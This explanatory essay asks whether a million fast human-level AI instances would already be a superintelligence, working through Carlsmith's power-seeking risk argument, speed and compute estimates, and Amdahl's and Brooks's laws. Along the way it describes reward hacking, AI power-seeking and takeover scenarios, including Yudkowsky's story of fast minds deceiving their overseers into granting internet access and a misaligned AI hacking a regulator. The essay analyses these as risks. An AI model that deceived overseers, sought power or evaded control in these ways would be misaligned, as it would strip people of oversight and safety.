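# Speed, numbers and quality: whether many fast human-level AIs would already be a superintelligence

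## The risk argument and how able it assumes AI to be

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds human ability in almost every field of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and it has since shaped the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some people who worry about such a catastrophe do not think AI has to be superintelligent to cause one. They assume only that AI will match the best human specialists, and they point out that software, unlike a specialist, can run fast and in a great many copies. But a million fast copies of an excellent mind might already be a superintelligence, in which case this assumption would be about as bold as assuming superintelligence outright.

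### The premises

The worry at issue is the risk argument: the argument that advanced AI with goals its makers did not intend could permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided it into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, makes do with four. Without the dates that both attach, the argument comes to something like this:

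1. Ability: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan in pursuit of goals, understand what power would do for those goals, and are able enough to be a serious threat if they sought it. (This is the premise that says how able the AI must be.)
2. Incentive: companies and governments will have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Misalignment: it is much harder to give these systems the goals their makers intend than to build ones that merely look good enough to deploy, so some deployed systems will have other goals.
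4. Power-seeking: some of those systems will try to gain and keep power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. Success: their attempts, taken together, will permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's remaining premise is that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That is a value judgment, and it doesn't depend on how able the AI is. When he published, he put the probability that all the premises hold by 2070 at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

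An AI can be misaligned without being malicious. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes a program that developers trained on a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely instead of winning races. The power-seeking premise rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, serve a very wide range of ends. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems could still use money to hire research assistants.

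People dispute each of these steps. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people who expect training to inevitably produce power-seeking have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He still regards misalignment as a real risk, but for messier reasons. Others dispute the ability premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites critics who doubt that anyone could build systems by 2070 that are powerful enough to disempower humanity. How able the AI would have to be is a separate question from whether it would have bad goals, and one can ask it without taking a position on premises 2 to 4.

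Carlsmith's premise is loose enough that a wide range of different machines would satisfy it. It requires a system that outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and business strategy, hacking and persuasion. He did not think this required superintelligence, or even "human-level AI" in the usual senses of the phrase, and the system could consist of many smaller systems interacting. He admitted he had erred on the side of including systems that might not be all that threatening, and said he had yet to hear of a threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger.

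### Two versions of the ability premise

Two ways of filling in the ability premise have become common.

- The superintelligence version assumes AI far beyond human ability. Humanity loses because its opponent thinks much better than it does.
- The capped-capability version assumes that no AI mind is more able than the best humans. If humanity loses, it loses to opponents who are as good as its own best people, and who are faster or more numerous.

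The superintelligence version turns up often in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the debate on AI risk into chains of reasoning, has 14 chains from 12 speakers in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. Another 6 chains, from 4 speakers, argue that people cannot control a much smarter entity because it can predict and exploit them. The usual reference for the capped-capability version is Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber humanity and control more resources than it does. Bales and colleagues call these two sources of danger "supercapability" and "supernumerosity". They add a third that can arise at more or less any level of ability: people might hand over power voluntarily, as when a military gives AI control of its drones.

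The capped-capability version is useful for persuading sceptics because they can accept it without believing in minds beyond the human range, or in the rapid self-improvement that is supposed to produce them. But it has this advantage only if the two versions are different, which depends on what counts as superintelligence.

Bostrom's book distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far better at thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide that an online reading group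 used for this chapter of the book, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

The phrase "no smarter than the best humans" limits the quality of an AI's thinking, but not its speed or the number of AIs. An AI population could stay within that limit and still qualify as a speed superintelligence, and perhaps as a collective one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy described the reverse case. They proposed making AI safer by restricting its hardware so that it would process information no faster than a brain, and noted that such a machine could still be superintelligent in quality.

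Carlsmith's wording shows how easy it is to confuse the two versions. His system has to outperform the best humans, but it can be a collection of smaller systems. A large group of capped minds could therefore meet his condition together even if no member met it alone, though the wording seems to require a mind above the cap.

### Why copies are cheap

Speed and numbers matter only if someone can run many fast copies of an AI model. A current model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer passes enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through the model and adjusts the parameters bit by bit to improve the outputs. Running the model, called inference, means computing an output from an input with the parameters fixed. The output comes in small pieces called tokens, each about the size of a short word. An instance is one running copy of the model, with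 its own task and memory. All instances share the same parameters, so the developer pays for training once, however many instances there are.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the difference. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations to generate a token. It also estimated that a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Suppose that a training run takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a round figure that US regulation once used as a threshold, and that each token takes 400 billion. The same amount of computation, spent on running the model, would then generate 250 trillion tokens. That is about a billion working days of human thought, or roughly four million working years at 250 days a year.

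This exchange rate may overstate how much human work the tokens represent, because a model's token may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought. Epoch AI's other method counts the tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks of known length, which gives 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a human working day. At that rate, the same computation would provide between 125,000 and 1.25 million working years. Even the low figure is a very large workforce for the amount of computation needed to make a single AI worker.

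Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a developer can use the hardware that trained a model to run a large number of copies of it at once, almost as soon as training ends.

AI has a strong tendency to be cheap to copy, but how many copies run at any given time is a separate question. Running a model is cheap per instance but expensive in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users and the other half to research and training. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each task, which makes each instance more expensive. Forethought points out that if the computing used by each instance rises a hundredfold, the same chips support a hundredth as many copies, and the first human-level systems might even cost more than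 the people they could replace. The first AI at the level of the best humans could therefore be scarce for a while.

### A standard population

Fixed numbers make "many fast copies" easier to reason about. An AI is top-human-level here if it matches but does not exceed the best human specialists in each cognitive field. The standard population is one million top-human-level instances, each running at ten times human speed.

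A population of a million is fairly conservative by the standards of published forecasts, though none of their numbers is solid. Amodei expects that the resources used to train what he calls powerful AI could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing resources. Both assume AI more able than any human, so only their figures for number and speed apply to a population capped at human ability. Cold Takes, which does assume human-like ability, estimated that several hundred million copies could run for about a year. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware OpenAI had in 2025 could support 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only work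 that AI could already do.

How much work does the standard population do? The useful measure is subjective time, which counts the thinking a mind gets done: at ten times human speed, one calendar year holds ten subjective years. For *N* instances running at *s* times human speed over *t* calendar years,

total labour = *N* × *s* × *t* = 1,000,000 × 10 × 1 = 10 million subjective person-years

serial thought = *s* × *t* = 10 × 1 = 10 subjective years

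Ten million person-years is nearly five times the work done in a year by the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. It is about a thousand times the work done in a year at the leading AI companies, based on Epoch AI's rough count of 10,000 employees. If anything, the figure is low, because a subjective year here includes nights and weekends, which a person would take off but an AI instance would not need to.

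The number of instances does not appear in the second line. Serial work consists of steps that must wait for earlier steps, so extra workers cannot speed it up. If a theory needed thirty years of connected thought, and no colleague could take any of the steps ahead of time, the standard population would need three calendar years to work it out, as would a single instance at the same speed. But the population could get through ten million separate leads that each need a year's attention in one calendar year. Ten million instances at ordinary human speed would supply the same labour in that year, but only one year of serial thought.

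These calculations include only thinking. Amodei notes of his own version that the response time of the physical world may limit the instances. For example, faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month.

### Real systems are uneven

"Top-human-level in everything" is an assumption made for the sake of argument. No existing system fits that description, and possibly none ever will, because AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

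Genewein and colleagues list a mathematical example of AI's strengths among the feats of 2026, a proof from OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI claims to have proved that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, a question that specialists had failed to settle. Longer stretches of ordinary work show the weaknesses. According to OpenAI figures from September 2026, relayed by the investor Tunguz, a human still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's AI agents completed successfully in the previous six months. A human expert who could produce the proof would not usually need such help during an afternoon's work.

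This unevenness makes it unlikely that anyone will build an AI capped exactly at the level of the best humans. By the time a system's weakest skills match those of the best specialists, its strongest will probably be well past that level. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect that the first AI to match the median person on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman on many of them. This makes the stipulated cap more useful here, because if a population that never exceeds the best humans at anything is a superintelligence, a real population whose weakest skills are just as good and whose strongest are better would be one too.

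Suppose the cap holds perfectly, and the standard population does ten million person-years of labour and ten years of serial thought each calendar year. Is that population already a superintelligence, or is it a rival to humanity that falls short of one?

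## Speed: the same mind run faster

By Bostrom's definition alone, the standard population may already qualify as superintelligent because of its speed. The definition doesn't require the human mind used for comparison to be outstanding, and Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, specifies a "typical" one. If ten times human speed counts as much faster, each instance in the standard population is a speed superintelligence regardless of the other 999,999.

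It is unclear whether ten times human speed counts, because the definition gives no number and Bostrom's own illustrations use far larger ones. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In his example of a friend dropping a teacup, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could watch the cup fall for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. Several hours is a little high, since a cup falling one metre lands in just under half a second, or about 75 minutes of subjective time at that speed. At ten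 times human speed, the fall would seem to last four and a half seconds, and a four-year thesis would take about five months if it needed only thought.

The large factors come from comparing hardware. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figures that computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons and that signals travel between them about two million times faster. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* explains the second figure as roughly the speed of light divided by 120 metres per second, the fastest that nerve fibres carry signals. But a computer may need many steps to do the work of one neuron. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that computing whether a neuron fires takes probably not much more than a thousand transistor switches in sequence. Dividing ten million by a thousand gives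 ten thousand, so Bostrom's smaller illustration is not absurd as a physical possibility, though nobody has built anything like it.

Genewein and colleagues require much less speed. Their informal criteria for superintelligence include doing the work in a tenth of the time or less and outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. The standard population thinks fast enough to meet the first condition, but speed alone doesn't show that it meets the second.

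### Three things people mean by speed

Someone who calls an AI fast could mean any of the following:

- Serial speed is how fast one line of thought runs.
- Throughput is how much work gets done per day in total. Extra instances raise it even if each one is slow.
- Completion time is how long a particular task takes from start to finish, including any waiting.

Speeding up one person tenfold and using ten people both raise throughput tenfold, but they can differ in how soon a task gets done. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

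Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) describes the same split in computing. One processor needs about a million steps to add up a million numbers. A million processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in about 20 rounds. But calculating how three planets move under each other's gravity can't be divided up this way, because each position depends on the one before. The longest chain of dependent steps is called the critical path, and only a faster processor can finish it sooner.

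### How fast current models are

The usual measure for language models is output speed, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines as tokens per second once the model has begun to generate. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a June ranking based on Artificial Analysis data, lists Inception's Mercury 2 as the fastest model at 1,075 tokens per second. It lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222, xAI's Grok 4.3 at 212 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex at 195. The most able models are often slower than these.

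At a round figure of 200 tokens per second, how a model's speed compares with a person's depends heavily on the activity. The comparison here assumes that a person reads about 240 words a minute and types about 40, with slightly more than one token to a word. For thinking and working, it uses Epoch AI's two figures for a human working day, which are 240,000 tokens of thought or 800,000 to 8 million tokens of GPT-5's software work.

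| Activity | Person | Model | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | about 5 tokens a second | several books in seconds | thousands of times |
| Producing text | about 1 token a second | 200 tokens a second | about 200 times |
| Thinking | about 8 tokens a second | 200 tokens a second | about 24 times |
| A day's software work | 8 hours | 67 minutes to 11 hours | 0.7 to 7 times |

Genewein and colleagues' figure for reading is already roughly the speed of Bostrom's ten-thousand-fold mind. Models read so quickly because they can process the tokens of an input in parallel, whereas most of them write one token at a time. The last row matters most for the standard population, and it shows the smallest speed advantage. On this estimate, a current model works at between slightly less than human speed and seven times human speed on the tasks it can do. The range is rough because it applies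 GPT-5's token counts to other models, but it suggests that ten times human speed is a modest extrapolation.

Output speed is also a poor guide to completion time. A model that needs fewer tokens finishes sooner at the same output speed, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, used the fewest tokens of any agent in its coding index. Models that reason at length to get better answers take longer to finish. The delay before the first token also adds to completion time, and it grows with the length of the input. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured this delay with reasoning switched off. In two GPT-5.6 models, each additional input token added more delay than the last, while in two Claude models the delay added per token stayed close to constant.

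Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated the 500,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. At ten tokens per line and 200 tokens per second, a single instance could generate that much code in about seven hours. The rest of the time presumably went on reasoning, running tests and fixing what failed.

### What faster thinking cannot shorten

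The computer scientist Gene Amdahl gave his name to a simple law about this. Suppose a task takes one unit of time at human speed. A share *p* of that time is thinking, and the rest, 1 − *p*, is waiting for things that do not depend on how fast anyone thinks. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, the thinking part shrinks to *p*/*s* and the waiting stays as it was. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so

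overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 100, the task takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of its former time, a gain of about 4.8. The gain can never exceed 5, because even an infinitely fast mind would have to wait for the remaining 0.2. At ten times human speed the gain is already 3.6, so the next tenfold increase in speed raises it only to about 4.8.

The shares in this table are guesses, meant only to show how much depends on the type of task.

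| Task | Share that is thinking | Gain at 10× speed | Gain at 100× speed | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| Software project | 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Drug trial | 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

A proof is close to pure thought, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof quickly. Speed therefore pays off almost in full, provided that the proof is within reach of a human mind in the first place. (A dog's mind would not find it at any speed.)

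Software is less clear-cut. Faster computers can shorten the time programmers wait for programs to compile and tests to run, but not the time they wait for customers to use the product and complain. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. A travel-booking program would be an example. If he is right, *p* for a finished product is well below *p* for a working prototype.

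Almost all the time in a drug trial is spent waiting. Dasey points out in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* that trials move at the pace of the disease and of patient recruitment. If thinking takes up about a tenth of a six-year trial, doing it ten times as fast would shorten the trial to about five and a half years.

However, Amdahl's law limits completion time, not throughput. An instance waiting for a trial can work on something else, and with enough laboratories and patients it could run hundreds of trials at once. The first cure would arrive hardly any sooner, but more cures might arrive in the same year.

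When a contest depends on who finishes first, even a modest gain in speed can decide it. Suppose hackers need two weeks to break into a network, and the defenders will find and close the hole after one week. If 80% of the hackers' time is thinking, doing that thinking 100 times faster gets them in after 2.9 days. They are less than five times faster overall, but they now win a contest they would have lost. Thinking ten times faster would also be enough, since it would get them in after 3.9 days. Sandberg gives examples of similar thresholds in engineering. An airbag is useful only if its controller decides to inflate it within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Once electronics could do that, engineers mostly used further gains in speed to make the decision more sophisticated.

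Defenders can use speed too. Narayanan cites the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended one another. The defences had to work in seconds instead of days or weeks. The danger arises when a fast attacker faces a defender who must still wait for people to confer. Speed does not guarantee good judgment, though, because a fast decision may be based on very little data. A commander who thinks at ten times human speed gets ten subjective minutes to study one minute of radar signals, but no additional signals.

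### A civilisation with half a billion years to spare

The short story *That Alien Message* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known picture of an overwhelming speed advantage. In its world, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, the stars begin to change brightness, one star every second. Nearly all the brainpower on Earth is devoted to studying the pattern. The changes stop after a month and a half, when there have been about four million, and don't start again until ten years later.

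People work out that each burst is one frame of a film from a universe with five dimensions of space. They have ten years to think about each frame, and by the third they understand much of that universe's physics. Eventually they conclude that their own world is a simulation run by beings who are slow and not very bright. Without ever raising the aliens' suspicion, they study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, and trick someone into mixing the ingredients for self-assembling nanomachines. From the start of the aliens' attempts to talk to them, this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

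Fitting half a billion years into three days requires a speed-up of about 60 billion, which is 60,000 times Bostrom's larger example. The standard population would fit thirty days into the same three days.

The aliens fail to notice mostly because the humans are so much faster, and can spend centuries on a plan before the aliens have time to become suspicious. This depends on the size of the speedup. If an opponent notices something odd within a day, a population running at ten times human speed has only ten subjective days, which may be enough to make a good plan but is not enough to rebuild physics.

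The decoding also depends on having many people. Many groups pursue rival theories, and occasionally someone shows only the first 32 rows of a frame to brilliant students who have never seen the data, to test whether their models predict the other 224. One very fast person could do most of this work in sequence, but could not look at a frame they had already studied as if for the first time.

Yudkowsky's humans are also smarter than the aliens. Their average IQ is 140, and the aliens' Einsteins are roughly equal to human undergraduates. In the last line he credits their victory to being smarter as well as faster. The moral he draws is also about quality, since he says that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his evidence. Yudkowsky claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", which would weigh every hypothesis against the evidence as probability theory requires, would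 be considering general relativity by the third frame of a film of a falling apple. The story doesn't establish this, because his humans get their results from a decade of a whole civilisation's work per frame, and he decides as the author that a decade is enough.

Yudkowsky is right that people leave a lot of information unused. In theory, each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so four million bits could narrow the possibilities enormously. But more thinking cannot extract information that the data do not contain. General relativity changes the fall of an apple by less than one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to record. An ideal reasoner might come up with general relativity from the film but could not confirm it, and Yudkowsky allows that Newton's theory might still be the favourite. To find out which theory was right, the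 reasoner would need further measurements.

### Waiting for the world

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks that most of science is like this. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence alone cannot solve problems. He is responding to a scenario much like the end of Yudkowsky's story, in which a new AI solves protein folding in hours, orders proteins by email and has nanotechnology within days. Kelly replies that nobody can discover how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, he says, and faster thinking does not speed up a cell's metabolism. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

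This is a strong argument against overnight discoveries, but Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science and does not estimate by how much. In terms of Amdahl's law, he has shown that *p* is less than 1. For the standard population, it matters a great deal whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.9.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extend the objection from laboratories to institutions. They argue that AI has its effects when people deploy it, and that deployment requires companies to reorganise and laws to change, which better technical design cannot speed up. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades.

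They also point to a limit unrelated to waiting. Massive computation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but they think forecasting elections is different because trained teams with simple tools already extract almost everything the available information allows. If so, a forecaster with ten times as long to think would do hardly any better. This is a prediction, not a finding, but it is a good reason not to treat every subjective year as equally productive.

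A fast mind can reduce the waiting by choosing its experiments better. At ten times human speed, an instance has ten subjective months to think during each month-long experiment, which it can spend getting more out of the last result and designing a more informative next step. If good planning cuts twelve rounds of experiments to four, the waiting falls from a year to four months, though each round still takes a month. The extra thinking time helps most where people have collected more data than they have analysed, as in Yudkowsky's story, and does little for Kelly's physicists, who have no collider.

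Simulation can replace some experiments. Kelly replies that scientists must still test a simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. That is true, but they don't have to repeat the whole test every time they use the simulation. Protein folding, an example in both Kelly's essay and Yudkowsky's story, supports both sides. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of proteins by computation, which spares biologists a great deal of laboratory work, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. Narayanan agrees in his conversation with Cotra that truly convincing simulations would count heavily against his view. Engineers have them for aircraft wings and computer chips, where they know the equations, but nobody has one for an ageing body or an electorate.

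Amdahl's law applies to a fixed method, and Sandberg warns against underestimating what people can gain by reformulating a problem, settling for an approximation or "cheating" on the cases that matter. Programs routinely solve practical instances of logic problems for which no efficient general method is known. Similarly, a drug developer could look for an early sign in the blood that predicts whether patients will survive, instead of waiting years to find out. But discovering that the sign is reliable takes a slow study.

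Work in some fields involves little waiting. Dasey, who is sceptical about rapid progress elsewhere, accepts that people who expect AI to take off quickly are probably right about mathematics and computer science, where checking an answer takes moments. Genewein and colleagues cite, among other examples, an AI that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

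This unevenness matters for the risk argument because speed helps some of the skills that Carlsmith named as sources of power more than others. Hacking benefits most, since much of it happens inside computers. Strategy benefits when an opponent is slow to respond. In scientific research, speed helps more with proofs than with drug trials, and AI research falls in between because its experiments take time on scarce chips. Persuasion gains least per conversation because the other person still listens at human speed, though a fast mind has longer to consider each reply.

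The institutional delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to anyone who needs permission, customers or public trust. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, replied in a conversation with Narayanan that the most cautious hospitals and law firms may take decades to adopt AI, but a catastrophe requires only one place where AI has explosive effects early. She also argued that regulation and customers' preferences will not hold back harmful uses the way they hold back helpful ones. A misaligned AI that wanted to sell a new drug would have to wait for a regulator's approval, but it could try to break into the regulator's computers without waiting for anyone.

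## Numbers: many human-level minds working together

The standard population can follow a million lines of thought at once, while a single fast mind can follow only one. To count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, those million minds would together have to far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. A group that could beat anyone at chess but do nothing else would not qualify. Existing thinking systems arguably include firms and states, so outperforming any one person would probably not be enough.

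According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom describes two ways to make a collective more intelligent: adding members and organising them better. More able members would also help, but here members are limited to human-level ability. Anyone with enough chips can add members, but organising them better requires working out how.

The guide suggests that a fast mind could probably do anything a comparable group of minds can do, at least as well, because it never has to divide up a task or explain itself to colleagues. A group might still have an advantage because its members often have different knowledge and approaches. The guide responds that one fast mind could also vary its approach over time. If that is right, adding more minds is a poor substitute for making one mind faster, but it may be much easier.

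### How many copies could run

One way to estimate the size of an AI population is to assume that a developer spends as much computation on running a model for a year as it spent on training it. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so

copies running for a year = training compute / (compute per second of one instance × 31.5 million)

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million comes from this calculation. In the footnotes to his Cold Takes essay, he assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run:

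10<sup>30</sup> / (10<sup>14</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 317 million copies

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and Karnofsky treats it as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they already have.

No known training run comes close to 10<sup>30</sup> operations. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. With Karnofsky's running cost, that gives

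5 × 10<sup>26</sup> / (10<sup>14</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 159,000 copies

This is closer to the staff of one large technology company than to a rival civilisation. The entire 2,000-fold gap comes from the training run. Karnofsky was imagining an AI built around 2036, and he took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's report estimating what such a system might need. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap would close in a little under five years.

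The formula oddly implies that the more compute an AI takes to train, the more copies of it there will be. If someone discovered a way to train human-level AI with less compute, the formula would predict a smaller population, even though the world would have just as many chips to run it on.

The compute needed to run each instance is also uncertain. At the compute per token assumed earlier for GPT-5, an instance thinking at human speed would need 3.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, a thirtieth of Karnofsky's figure, and Grok 4's training compute would support 4.8 million such instances. If each instance had to match a person's daily software work, the same compute would support only 140,000 to 1.4 million. Karnofsky's figure is therefore near the high end of what a recent model needs, though an AI that matched top humans might need more.

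All of these figures are for copies at human speed. If running a copy ten times as fast takes ten times as much computing, the standard population needs as much computing as ten million copies at human speed. That is about 63 times Grok 4's training compute every year using Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy needs, or about twice using the lowest of the GPT-5 figures.

### Populations on real hardware

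A company's total hardware is a better guide to the population it could run than the computing power used for one training run. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI starts from the chips the company used to run models in 2025, equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The capacity of those chips and data on ChatGPT use suggest an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a worker thinks 240,000 tokens a day, that is equivalent to 80 million workers. A comparison based on software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million, and the estimate of 7 million combines the two methods. Epoch AI also divided the same computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and got only about 100,000 workers. The results differ by a factor of up to 800 on identical hardware because nobody knows how much computation is equivalent to an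 hour of human thought.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) makes a similar estimate for the whole industry, based on forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, using memory shipped through 2027. Billions of agents could run on cheaper open models. Delays in building data centres could postpone these numbers, but counting chips alone can understate growth. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

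Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. That is a small fraction of the number the hardware estimates suggest could run, though it excludes agents used elsewhere in the company and by all of its customers.

| Population | Size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes' hypothetical AI | 317 million | One training budget, spent again over a year |
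| Grok 4's training compute at the same running cost | 159,000 | The same |
| Grok 4's training compute at GPT-5's estimated running cost | 140,000 to 4.8 million | The same |
| Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, 2025 | 7 million | Capacity of one company, for tasks AI can do |
| Li and Bye's estimate for chips shipped through 2027 | 33 to 171 million | Capacity of the whole industry |
| Anthropic, 2026 | about 30,000 | Agents running at once on one platform |

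If anyone builds a human-level AI with running costs like those of today's models, hardware that exists or will soon exist could therefore plausibly run a million instances. It is harder to say how much they could achieve together.

### Why output does not keep up with numbers

Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling researchers and their resources may not double useful research, although doubling bakeries and ovens can double the bread. Two research teams might write the same paper, and the second copy adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people work on them at the same time and combine the results.

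Economists usually allow for diminishing returns by assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by a fixed percentage. If a doubling sped it up by 41%, a million times as many researchers would speed it up about a thousandfold. Trammell argues that even this is too generous because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not manage this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He concludes that today's tools put a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful, though better tools can raise it. For example, a good simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once.

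Serial steps are one cause of the ceiling. Amdahl's law applies to extra workers as well as to extra speed, with *p* now standing for the share of a task that workers can divide among themselves. If 99% of a project can be divided, a thousand workers finish it about 91 times as fast as one worker, and a million finish it about 100 times as fast. If the indivisible 1% consists of thinking, running every instance ten times as fast would shorten that part too, raising the gain from 100 to 1,000.

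A step that must go through a scarce resource has much the same effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. More coding agents would then lengthen the queue for review unless the reviewers became faster or Anthropic trusted the agents to review each other's work.

Communication is another cost. The computer scientist Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described the problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law, as people now call it, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, which takes up the time of the people who were doing the work, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. If every pair of workers has to talk, *N* workers need

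*N*(*N* − 1) / 2

channels of communication. That is 45 for a team of ten and about 500 billion for a million instances.

Large organisations avoid most of these conversations by using a hierarchy. If every manager in a company had ten direct reports, six levels of managers could connect a million workers, and a message between any two of them would need at most twelve steps. But managers have to summarise what they pass on, and they may leave out a detail that looks unimportant to them but that someone elsewhere needs. Hierarchies also take time to respond. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop in the American chain Target. An employee can step in at once, but the company as a whole did its thinking about theft months or years earlier, when it designed its procedures.

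Workers can also duplicate effort without knowing it. Suppose that a million instances each choose one of a million equally promising leads at random. About 368,000 leads would go unexplored because many instances would choose the same ones. A shared list of who is doing what would easily fix this. But if only 100,000 leads were worth following, nine out of ten instances would have no useful lead of their own, even with the list.

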